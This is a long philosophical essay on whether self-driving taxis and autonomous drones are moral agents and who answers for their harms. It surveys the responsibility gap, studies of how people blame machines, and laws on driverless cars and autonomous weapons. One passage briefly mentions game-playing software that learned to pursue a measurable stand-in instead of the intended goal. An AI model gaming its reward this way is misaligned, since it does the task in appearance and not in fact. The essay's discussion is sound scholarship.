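In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies that each ability a moral agent needs could exist without consciousness. Believing that Switzerland is a country, for example, doesn't feel like anything. Unlike Floridi, Sanders and Sullins, she keeps the demanding conditions. She requires a moral agent to act on beliefs, desires and intentions, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why acts are wrong.

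Pain is the hardest case for Semler. A nonconscious agent wouldn't know how pain feels, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this knowledge is enough to work out one's obligations. She says people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus.

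Véliz can answer that those people have all felt some pain, which they can extend to the octopus. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. But she doubts that a little experience is enough for this kind of understanding, because someone who has only ever been sad can't claim on that basis to understand depression.

Semler seems to have the stronger argument about knowledge, but an agent can know right from wrong without caring about it. St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, imagine a man called John who knows right from wrong but can't care about anything. Even if he had always been a model citizen, they say, people would worry about having him around. They put today's robots in the same category. Semler answers that a desire is whatever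 combines with beliefs to produce action, so a nonconscious agent could want other people to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it wouldn't enjoy satisfying them. Whether this counts as caring depends on whether caring has to feel like something, which is close to the original disagreement.

This reply does little to support counting today's machines as moral agents. One of Semler's tests for moral understanding is whether an agent can explain in its own words why an act is wrong, then draw the right conclusion about a similar case. Nothing in Waymo's account of its software suggests that its taxis can do this. A language model can produce such explanations, but Semler doesn't assume that using moral words accurately is enough for having moral concepts.

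A weapon that met these standards would create a new problem. In *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, Zárdai (2023) argues that a machine without humanlike capacities shouldn't decide whom to kill, and that it would be cruel to create a machine with such capacities just to send it to war. He assumes that a machine with these capacities would be conscious. If Semler is right, a machine could be a moral agent that nobody can wrong, and creating it for war might not be cruel.

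### Doing the right thing for no reason

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised two objections to autonomous weapons. The first, as *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains, is that engineers would have to program a weapon to replicate human moral judgment, which no set of rules can capture. Véliz makes a similar point with a robot that is meant to avoid making people suffer and so follows a rule against making them cry. The robot would refuse to vaccinate children. Its engineers could add an exception for vaccinations, but it would eventually meet a case they hadn't thought of.

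Semler replies that this is a problem with how people program machines, and that a nonconscious agent needn't follow a rulebook. A trained driving network doesn't follow one. But training also relies on stand-ins, because engineers can reward only what they can measure. The software that ran past the coin in the video game had learned to pursue a stand-in.

The second objection applies even to a weapon that always hits the right target. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that it wouldn't act for the right reasons, because it can't treat anything as a reason. They compare it with two soldiers. One is a racist who obeys every rule in a just war but joined it to kill people he hates. The other is a sociopath who is indifferent to moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even if neither killed the wrong person. The weapon is more like the sociopath, since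 it doesn't act out of hatred.

The three philosophers conclude that there is a serious reason not to use such weapons, though other considerations, such as a large enough drop in mistakes, could outweigh it. The same reasoning applies to a driverless car that has to choose between endangering its passenger and endangering a pedestrian. They don't want to condemn driverless cars, which they expect to be beneficial because they would make fewer errors of perception and skill. This seems reasonable for most driving. The Santa Monica taxi braked without caring about the girl, but she was no worse off for that. A taxi also seldom has to decide whose life to risk, while an autonomous weapon may routinely decide whom to kill.

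*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) answers that real soldiers fall short of the ideal, so a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons may be preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. This may be a good argument about whether to send soldiers or weapons into battle, but it accepts that the weapon doesn't act for the right reasons.

A reply that bears on moral agency must show that a machine could act for reasons. Semler says that if a nonconscious agent believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps, it has acted for a moral reason. In another example, a man called Aleks can get home quickly by a path on which he would injure a bystander. To respond to moral reasons, he must notice that he would injure the bystander and count that against taking the path. The invented car behind the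 cyclist does something like this, because the risk of hitting her counts against passing. But the car's formula adds that risk to the seconds lost as if they were the same kind of thing, and a collision differs from a delay only in being given a bigger number.

### Taking someone else's word for it

Gudmunsen thinks a machine could respond to moral reasons without being conscious, but he doubts that today's kinds of artificial agent could both do so and be autonomous in the philosopher's sense. He imagines a "Moral Decision Machine" that responds to moral reasons well enough, and argues that it still isn't responsible for what it does because it relies on *moral deference*, or taking moral judgments from someone else.

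Deferring to others about facts is harmless, as when someone asks a pharmacist whether two drugs are safe together, but deferring about morality seems different. Suppose a man stops beating his dog only because a neighbor he trusts has told him it is wrong. He now does the right thing without understanding why beating the dog was wrong. A machine that takes its moral judgments from people is in a similar position. If it stopped deferring, its judgments would be its own, but we would have less reason to expect them to be good.

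When the Austin taxi sent its question about the school bus, it deferred to a human about a fact. It was already relying on people's moral judgment, because they had decided earlier how much caution a school bus calls for. According to the Ukrainian account, the Zaporizhzhia drone left the judgment of what was worth destroying to its makers and operators.

Deference alone doesn't rule out moral agency. Everyone starts out deferring to parents, and some adults follow a religious authority all their lives. We still say such people do wrong when they are cruel. But they can at least notice that a command seems cruel and wonder whether to obey it. A self-driving taxi's deference is complete, because its software has no moral view of its own that could conflict with what it was given.

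### Desires about desires

In his 1997 essay on HAL, Dennett held that culpability requires desires about one's own desires, which have more to do with reflection than with feeling. A smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to stop wanting cigarettes has a higher-order desire of this kind. The requirement is plausible because someone who can assess her own desires can side with them or resist them, so we can learn more from her actions about which desires she endorses. In the film, HAL admits to having made some very poor decisions, which suggests that it has beliefs about its own beliefs.

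The Austin taxi came closer to this than one might expect. It presumably sent its question because its software had recorded that its classification of the bus was uncertain, and such a record is a little like a belief about a belief. But no published account describes a taxi assessing its own goals, and the reports on the Zaporizhzhia drone contain nothing of the kind.

One may object that the condition is too easy to meet. Engineers could add a second program that monitors the first and adjusts its weights, much as one thermostat might set another. Few people would think this makes the car culpable. If it doesn't, higher-order states aren't enough for culpability, and the second program must also understand what it is assessing.

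Reflection also probably isn't necessary for every morally good act. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. Huck misjudges his own desires but still acts well. However, Huck can reflect, even if he does it badly. The example shows that a good act can go against the agent's reflection, but not that something incapable of reflection could be a moral agent.

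### Answering to somebody

Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby set more conditions than most. In their view, a moral agent must be part of a culture with moral practices, have a suitable body, be in some real sense alive, be aware of itself and have sophisticated moral concepts. It must also communicate its moral agency through some system of signs.

DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, keeps the requirement that a moral agent have a body but drops the requirement of consciousness. She adds learning, empathy and an aim toward the good. Empathy here requires only that a machine recognize that others have needs and respond to them, which includes telling a toddler from a magazine rack. A self-driving taxi has a body and can tell a child from a traffic cone. It does worse on aim, because DeBaets says that an agent must intend to do good, not just happen to do it while trying to do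 something else. A robot that always obeyed the laws of war probably wouldn't be a full moral agent on her view either.

Communication matters because answering for an act usually means answering to somebody. A self-driving taxi signals its turns and queries remote staff, but after a crash the company explains what happened. Some driving models generate written reasons, but these are too weakly linked to the car's path to replace the company's explanation.

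It may also be unclear which machine should answer for an act. St Amant and colleagues imagine that someone tracks down a robot and demands an explanation for something bad it did. The robot could truthfully reply that it is only an exact copy of the culprit, that its software is now a newer version, or that it consists of this body plus the internet. All three replies fit a Waymo taxi to some extent, because the cars share software, the company updates it, and remote staff contribute to some decisions.

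St Amant and colleagues compare this with drivers who all roll through the same stop sign. If one of them hits a child, people blame that driver, though the others were just as careless. A company that corrects every car after one crash is responding to what the other cars would have done, which is sensible engineering but differs from how people usually assign blame.

Parthemore and Whitby's last condition, the ability to communicate, is probably too strong. A woman with total paralysis may be unable to communicate anything, but she can still regret a lie she told last year or resolve to forgive someone. Communication looks more like our best evidence of moral agency than part of it. They could reply that she learned to think morally by talking with other people. That is true, but the condition would then require only that she communicated in the past, not that she can do so now.

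### Borrowed intentions

In 2006 the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She thinks a computer's behavior meets most of the traditional conditions for moral action, but the computer doesn't freely form an intention to act. She still distinguishes it from a falling rock, because its designers built purposes into it and its users add their own. When people act with a computer, she says, the designer, the machine and the user all contribute to the action and are all open to moral evaluation.

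Johnson's view closely fits the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia attack, in which the drone carried out choices that its makers and operators had made. It fits the Cruise crash less well, because the designers wanted the car to get out of traffic after a collision, but nobody wanted it to drag a woman to the curb. Johnson can reply that people often intend an act without intending its results, as when someone closes a car door and catches a friend's hand.

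The best reply to Johnson is that a company's intentions also come from people, its directors and staff, yet many philosophers regard companies as moral agents. If a self-driving taxi doesn't qualify because its intentions come from people, the company that made it seems not to qualify either. Johnson could answer that a company's intentions belong to people who take part as it acts, whereas a drone in flight carries out intentions that people formed earlier.

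### Do the undemanding criteria change the subject?

Véliz writes that being a moral agent "just means that one is responsible for one's moral actions." If so, someone who calls a self-driving taxi a moral agent but says that nobody can blame it is using the term in a different sense. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri raised a related objection in 2026, distinguishing mere behavior from action. Even Semler, who is sympathetic to artificial moral agents, calls Floridi and Sanders's criteria and Sullins's "highly revisionary".

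Defenders can say that "moral agent" never had one settled meaning. Semler finds that philosophers use it for things that have obligations, can be praised or blamed, act competently in moral matters or are accountable to others, and notes that a thing can meet some of these descriptions without meeting others. This helps Sullins, whose third question is about duties. It helps Floridi and Sanders less, because none of the uses Semler finds is simply being an agent that can cause good or harm.

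They can also say that nobody can verify the strict criteria, even in humans. Gudmunsen uses this to argue against requiring consciousness. He says people are good at telling who is a moral agent but don't know who is conscious, so consciousness can't be one of the conditions they apply. He considers two objections: that we may reasonably claim to know other humans are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. For example, a painting is a Vermeer only if Vermeer painted it, however hard that is to establish.

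Gudmunsen answers by limiting the argument to nonhumans, whose consciousness is much harder to determine. But this weakens his other premise, that people are good at telling who is a moral agent. They agree about which humans are moral agents but disagree about chimpanzees, companies and robots.

The complaint about verification also applies mainly to consciousness. An agent's behaviour largely shows whether it can explain why an act was wrong, revise an aim or respond to criticism. Semler's position is attractive because it drops the condition that is hardest to check and keeps those that connect moral agency with responsibility. She answers the charge that she too has diluted the concept by arguing that her agent can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, as the usual definitions require. She acknowledges that someone who thinks responsibility depends on emotion won't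 accept this. But she is harder to accuse of describing something other than moral agency than Floridi and Sanders are. By her criteria, neither the taxi nor the drone is a moral agent.

### The dog, the child and the company

| Criterion | Dog | Three-year-old | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders's conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sullins's three questions | Perhaps, for a guide dog | Hardly; she has few duties | Arguably |
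| Consciousness | Yes | Yes | No, though its members are conscious |
| Acting for moral reasons | Most say no | Sometimes | Through its members |
| Desires about desires | Probably not | Barely | In a sense; it can vote to change its aims |
| Explaining itself to others | No | A little | Yes |
| Intentions of its own | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Floridi and Sanders's test gives the same result for all three. But people don't usually think a dog that bites a mail carrier has done wrong in the way a company does when it hides a defect in its brakes, and the test leaves out whatever explains that difference.

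Consciousness alone would also be a poor criterion, since it would count the dog as a moral agent and exclude the company. Himma and Véliz can still exclude the dog, because they say only that consciousness is necessary. They can say that people who condemn the company are really condemning its members, or that the company is a moral agent only because it contains conscious people. But a taxi fleet together with its engineers and remote staff also contains conscious people, so the second answer would allow a moral agent made up partly of machines.

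The child may be the most informative case. Between the ages of three and twelve, she becomes much more of a moral agent, though she was already conscious at three. She gains a grasp of moral concepts and reasons, and the ability to reflect on what she wants and explain what she did. This supports Semler's choice of conditions. But every child who acquires these abilities is conscious, so the case doesn't show that they would be enough for moral agency in something that had never felt anything.

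### How should people treat the machines?

In 2020 Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe argued that the debate between the standard and functional conceptions of moral agency was deadlocked, conceptually confused and of little help in making decisions. They proposed setting it aside and asking how far people *should* include machines in practices that normally assume the participants are moral agents, such as trusting, blaming and demanding explanations.

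Véliz finds it unsatisfying to stop asking whether machines are truly moral agents, because people have practical reasons for asking. If a machine isn't a moral agent, somebody else has to take responsibility for what it does. Behdadi and Munthe could reply that who should take responsibility is the kind of decision they want to discuss directly. But whether a machine should take part in a practice depends partly on whether it can do what the practice requires, so some of the old questions about moral agency still need answers, though they are easier to answer for one practice at a time.

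A soldier who surrenders by raising her hands relies on the enemy to recognize the gesture and treat it as a reason to stop. Nothing in the reports on the Zaporizhzhia drone suggests that it could do either. That is a reason not to send a weapon like it against people who might surrender, whether or not it counts as a moral agent.

A pedestrian who steps into a crosswalk also counts on the driver to stop, and a self-driving taxi that yields reliably can fill that role. But it can't replace the driver after a near miss, when the pedestrian shouts and the driver apologizes or argues back. The taxi doesn't respond to the shouting, though the pedestrian can complain to the company.

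## Who answers for the harm: shared agency, blame and the law

A pedestrian who complains to Waymo after a near miss assumes that the company answers for its cars. Calling the car a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense wouldn't change that, because they distinguish being the source of a harm from being to blame for it. But some philosophers fear that the more a machine's acts are its own, the less anyone can fairly blame the people who built and used it. If blaming the machine makes no sense either, nobody is left to answer for the harm.

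### Machines that learn on the job

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) gave this problem its name. Matthias starts from the view that the operator of a machine is normally responsible for the results if it works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Responsibility depends on control, and a user who knows what a candle will do can decide how to use it.

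Machines that keep learning while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was to cross and uses these records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not send it there, and the programmer chose a suitable learning method and wrote it correctly. The route depended on what the vehicle had recorded since landing. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child.

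His argument is roughly this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behavior.
2. Nobody can predict or control in detail a machine that changes its own rules during use.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines do.

This argument mostly doesn't apply to Waymo's taxis, because they don't change their rules during a trip. The company can test a finished version before releasing it. But another of Matthias's points does apply to them. He thinks programmers lose some control as soon as they replace written code with a trained network, since they can find out what it has learned only by testing it.

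Matthias rejects statistics as a solution. He says that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular elevator won't make an error. But a company that knows its cars' error rate can decide whether the rate is low enough to put them on the road, and that is a kind of control. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly advertising its dangers.

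Premise 1 is also too strong. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) imagines a dangerous device that runs on a randomizing program. Someone who knows this and uses the device anyway is responsible for the harm it does, even though she can't predict or control its behavior. Nyholm concludes that unpredictability alone can't create a responsibility gap, and that the machine would also have to be an agent in its own right.

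### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers such a weapon. An aircraft run by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. It doesn't mistake them for a threat, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who could be charged in this case.

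The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. Sparrow thinks that blaming programmers for the choices of a weapon that learns from experience is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow replies that this treats a "smart" weapon as if it were merely an inaccurate one. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish her for its choices.

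That leaves the machine, which Sparrow thinks could be responsible only if it could deserve punishment, and punishment has to make the offender suffer. The suffering must be real enough that we would feel we had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. Dismantling a drone doesn't meet this condition. Armies wanted robots so that they could fight without risking anyone who matters, and a weapon that could suffer in this way would defeat that purpose.

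Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death, because people owe at least that much respect to their enemies and those enemies' grieving relatives.

He didn't think the weapons of 2007 had reached this point, and he compared them to artillery. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems similar to those weapons. According to the Ukrainian account, its operators knew where they were sending it and roughly what it would look for, so they can answer for the deaths even if no court ever tries them.

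Sparrow's argument about future weapons assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is doubtful, as the case of the mafia boss and his hired assassin showed. Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers also counts against it. He says that children have enough autonomy to escape their commander's control but not enough to be responsible themselves, so nobody is responsible for the people they kill. But if a man gives a ten-year-old a rifle and sends him into a village, most people would blame the man *more* because he can't control what the child will do. The first person the International Criminal Court convicted, in 2012, was a Congolese militia leader who had used children under 15 as soldiers. Sparrow could correctly reply that the crime was recruiting and using the children, not the killings they carried out, but the relatives of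 the dead would at least know whom to hold to account.

### Could punishing a robot serve a purpose?

The philosopher Zac Cogley, writing in The Gradient, rejects Sparrow's claim that only something that suffers can deserve punishment. He imagines a future robot with *machine guilt*, error correction that serves the function of guilt without any feeling. If the robot also told people that it accepted their criticism and was changing its behavior, Cogley thinks it would deserve blame, because blame would serve its usual purpose of marking an act as wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge it.

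People might then disable or destroy the robot to express their condemnation. Cogley concedes that this may not strictly count as punishment if it doesn't harm the robot, so he calls it "punishment*". But it could still teach that robot and others, and help restore trust. He says that if only the satisfaction of hurting the offender is missing, we should question our desire for it instead of the robot's fitness for punishment.

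He also admits that engineers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong. Disabling these robots would then teach them nothing more, and would only be a ceremony for the benefit of people. It might comfort a victim's family, but it could do so just as well if the robot had no moral abilities at all.

Cogley says his argument doesn't cover existing weapons. For these he accepts a standard proposed by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. An army may use an autonomous weapon if it endangers civilians less than an all-human force would and if the risk is as low as technology allows. They compare such a weapon to a bridge properly built to survive a once-in-500-years storm. If a worse storm destroys the bridge, nobody is to blame. On this view, some deaths with no one to blame are acceptable, as long as people can be blamed for setting the risk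 too high. A drone attack on a gas station in a city would be hard to defend by that standard, whatever the drone's error rate.

### Nyholm's ladder

Nyholm thinks writers such as Sparrow create the responsibility gap by picturing the machine as acting alone. He agrees that self-driving cars and military robots are agents, and asks what kind. He ranks the kinds from less to more advanced by what an agent can do, always within a limited area such as traffic.

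| Kind of agency | What it takes | Self-driving car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled | Pursuing a goal within rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised and deferential | Doing so under an authority who can stop the agent or take over | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can also act unsupervised |
| Responsible | Understanding criticism, and defending or changing one's conduct in response | No | No | Yes |

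A simple robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has basic agency. A soccer player has principled agency because she tries to score without breaking the rules, and supervised agency when a referee is watching. To be a responsible agent, she must also be able to discuss whether her actions were right, and sometimes to stand by them when others object.

A self-driving car has basic agency because it uses sensors and an internal model of the street to head for its destination. Its agency is principled because it follows traffic rules, and supervised because somebody can always take over, stop it or change its software. It is not a responsible agent, because it can't discuss reasons for and against what it did or take responsibility for it.

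On this ladder the child ranks no higher than the car, although she can do far more kinds of things. Nyholm separates them by whether they ever act on their own initiative. A girl who plays with her toys while her parents watch is supervised, but she acts on her own initiative. When her parents tell her to rake the leaves and check that she does it their way, they are acting together, even if she does all the raking. Nyholm calls this *collaborative agency*. A car only ever acts collaboratively, because riders choose its destinations while designers and lawmakers decide how safely it should drive.

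One may object that "collaboration" is too strong a word, because people who move a sofa together each know that the other is lifting, whereas a car doesn't know that it has partners. But "using a tool" doesn't quite fit either, since a car, unlike a hammer, follows rules and finds its own way around a closed street. Nyholm needs only the weaker claim that the car carries out other people's aims under their authority, which is hard to dispute.

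### Bank robbers, cars and military robots

Nyholm's account of responsibility begins with an adult and a child who rob a bank. The robbery was the adult's idea. The child holds the gun and carries out most of the robbery, while the adult watches and would give orders if necessary. The adult is responsible because he started and supervises the robbery and is the only fully responsible agent involved.

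The same reasoning applies to cars, but the adult's role can fall to different people. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that neither the system nor the driver had detected, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible." Nyholm thinks this is the right model for a car whose occupant watches the road and would take over if needed. Three months earlier, a Google test car had hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some responsibility and promised to improve the software. Nyholm says that when a company monitors its cars and updates them until they drive the way the company wants, the people who make and update the cars are mainly responsible.

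Nyholm's military cases have the same structure. If officers set a robot's goals and will stop using it when it doesn't serve those goals, the officers are responsible. If its designers also keep adjusting it until the officers are satisfied, the designers share the responsibility, and it is hard to decide how much each group bears. There might be a real responsibility gap if a robot appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere and joined the fighting. But as long as people build the robot and send it there, Nyholm has no doubt that some of them are responsible.

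He suggests identifying the people responsible by asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands how it works. Ownership and official roles also matter. St Amant and colleagues likewise want to trace a military robot's actions back to the people behind it, and add that letting robots roam with nobody accountable would itself be a questionable moral decision.

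### A taxi with no driver and a drone with no link

Nyholm wrote when nearly every self-driving car still had a person behind the wheel. A Waymo taxi carries only passengers. They can ask the car to stop but don't have to watch the road, so a passenger reading in the back seat isn't supervising the car.

Nyholm's questions still point fairly clearly to Waymo. The company monitors the taxi, decides how it drives, and understands its software better than anyone else. It also runs the service, which avoids a difficulty Nyholm left open about cars that customers own but the maker keeps updating. If the Santa Monica taxi was going too fast near a school, Waymo should answer for it.

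His questions are less helpful inside the company. In Austin, the remote assistant who gave the wrong answer was the human closest to the mistake, but other people designed a system that let one wrong answer send a car past a stopped school bus. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

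The drone that has lost its link is a harder case. Nyholm says people are responsible because they start, supervise and manage what the machine does, but nobody can supervise this drone in its last seconds. He allows that real responsibility gaps could appear if people lose control of a machine altogether, which leaves open whether jamming the drone's radio creates one.

Losing the link doesn't seem to relieve the pilot of responsibility. The pilot chose the truck as a target before the link failed, and anyone who flies drones in Ukraine knows that links fail. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that armies would want weapons that could work without a link, because the enemy would attack the link first. A commander who uses a drone that keeps going after jamming has accepted in advance that no one may be able to call it off. She is in much the same position as the owner of the randomizing device.

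This suggests that supervision matters less to Nyholm's conclusion than he implies. His officers "supervise" a robot partly in the sense that they will stop using it if it performs badly, but that cannot stop a munition already in the air. They are responsible for a particular strike because they launched the weapon knowing what it might do. This would still be true if the weapon were a much better candidate for moral agency than today's drones are.

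### Whom people blame

Philosophers often appeal to what people would say about such cases, and psychologists have surveyed people to find out. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes crashes in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian. The backup could override the main driver, and each could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the car was on a safe course until the backup swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver failed to avoid her and the backup failed to step in.

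When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. In the first study, which had 786 participants, a machine in charge of the car scored 57 out of 100 for blame if its backup was human, but 68 if its backup was another machine. In the second study, a fully autonomous car scored 76, and a machine that made the same mistake with a human backup scored 60. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference. The difference disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

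Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore let carmakers off too lightly, and suggested national safety rules instead. A Miami case decided in August 2025 is a partial test of this concern. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot had driven through a junction and killed a 22-year-old woman while its driver was reaching for his phone. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, as the experiments predict. But it did not let the company off lightly, because it also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

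*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that Franklin and colleagues, by contrast, found more blame for automated drivers than for human ones in every situation they tested. The results may differ because Awad and colleagues' participants could shift blame from a machine to a human in the same car, which isn't possible when each story has only one driver.

For weapons, the best-known experiments come from the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues. The three surveys in *AI in the Sky* (2019) described a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI deciding whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching it would put a child's life at risk, and calling it off would risk a terrorist attack. About 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, compared with 51% for the autonomous drone. Among those who were comfortable making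 such judgments, more than 80% thought the missile should be launched, whether the pilot, the drone or the AI was deciding.

Participants blamed humans and machines differently, depending on what each decided. Malle and colleagues attribute this difference to the chain of command. People readily think of a pilot as acting within a military hierarchy that can justify his decision, but are slower to think of a machine that way. Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, report the same broad pattern across several studies, in which many people were willing to judge machines morally and hold them to the norms they apply to humans.

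These results are evidence against the claim that the ordinary idea of doing wrong doesn't apply to machines, but they are much weaker evidence that machines are moral agents. In Awad and colleagues' main results, the "machine" score averages ratings of the car with ratings of the company that made it, and averages blame with causal responsibility. A high score could therefore mean that participants blamed the manufacturer.

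Asking people directly about moral agency also has problems. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (*Behavioral Sciences*, 2025) reports a study in which about 270 participants read about an AI or a human driver deciding whom to sacrifice. On average, they gave the AI a lower score for moral agency, 3.06 against 3.52. But nearly all of the gap came from cases where the driver made the utilitarian choice, the one that does the most good overall, for which the human scored 4.34 and the AI 3.30. When the driver instead followed a moral rule against that choice, the human scored 2.68 and the AI 2.80, which isn't a significant difference. A human driver surely doesn't become much more of a moral agent by making the utilitarian choice, so the scores must partly measure something else, such as approval of the decision.

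People can also be wrong about what they are judging. Cogley describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie refused to admit that participants had won a game. Afterward, 65% of them held it at least somewhat accountable, and none said the same of a vending machine. The experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so it wasn't making any decisions itself.

Whom people blame also depends on which parties they can choose from. In the experiments of *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants judged both owners and the property that acted for them, and never blamed the property more. The paper suggests that people who see harm look for an agent to blame, and might blame the property more if it were the only candidate. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* studies this by having mock jurors divide fault in cases involving generative AI, first with the AI as an option and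 then without it. If jurors must reassign the fault they would have put on a machine, it matters a great deal whether they put it on the company or the victim.

### Driverless cars before the law

No legal system punishes a self-driving car for the harm it does. Courts and regulators look for a person or company to hold responsible, and they don't always choose the same one.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her almost six seconds earlier but kept changing its classification of her, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) incorrectly reports that they named Uber's poor safety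 culture as the most likely cause. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

This case seems to fit Awad and colleagues' finding, since both the human and the machine failed and the human took the criminal blame. Nyholm's model of the attentive supervisor supports part of the result, because watching the road was the operator's job. But Uber had given one person the dull task of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and had switched off the car's emergency braking.

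When no one is behind the wheel, the company is the obvious party to pursue. After the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, California suspended the company's permit for driverless cars. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The fine was for its employees' concealment rather than the car's driving. The investigation into the more recent Santa Monica crash is still open.

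Ordinary traffic offenses exposed a smaller gap. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024 that took effect in July 2026, lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's motor vehicle department within 72 hours. The notice is less like a driver's fine than a complaint to the department, which can restrict or withdraw the company's permit.

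Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns legal responsibilities in advance. Each self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself but still has duties such as insuring it. For vehicles without such a person, a licensed operator takes on those duties. The Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government expects to have it fully in force in the second half of 2027.

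The Act comes close to writing Nyholm's questions into law. Under it, responsibility depends on who controls the driving and who can fix it, not on whether the car is an agent. Legal language can still make a car sound like an agent. In 2016, the US road-safety regulator told Google that it would interpret "driver" in some federal vehicle standards as meaning the self-driving system. Those standards deal with matters such as where to put the brake controls, and the regulator was not proposing to blame the software for anything.

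### Weapons and the treaty talks

In 2019, the countries that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One requires people to remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines." Here "accountability" has its ordinary sense, not Floridi's. The principle limits what governments may do, so a government could accept it whatever its view of moral agency.

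Under the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, commanders can be guilty of crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. That rule applies only when a subordinate commits a crime, which a drone can't do. Prosecutors would more naturally treat the drone as a weapon and charge whoever launched it. But attacking civilians is generally a war crime only if someone meant to attack them. If an officer sends an autonomous weapon against tanks and it hits a bus, she may have been careless but not guilty of a war crime. This leaves a kind of responsibility gap, though it comes from how the law defines the crime and not from the machine's agency. The officer's country can still owe compensation.

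As of early October 2026, the talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding agreement by 2026, and a group of government experts has been drafting possible elements of one. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. It agreed on a definition this year, but the definition isn't binding. The convention's members are due to consider the group's work at a review conference in November 2026.

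### "The system decided"

Many critics suspect that calling machines moral agents will mostly benefit the people who sell and use them. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people who credit an AI with too much agency may excuse a harmful result by saying that "the system decided." An officer could say this about a strike, or a company about a crash.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term *ethics sink* for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost in this way. They write about government offices, but their main point also applies to armies and taxi companies. They argue that using AI never makes an ethics sink inevitable. People create one, and make it possible to blame the machine, when they design an organization without clear lines of human accountability or buy a system whose workings their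 staff can't check.

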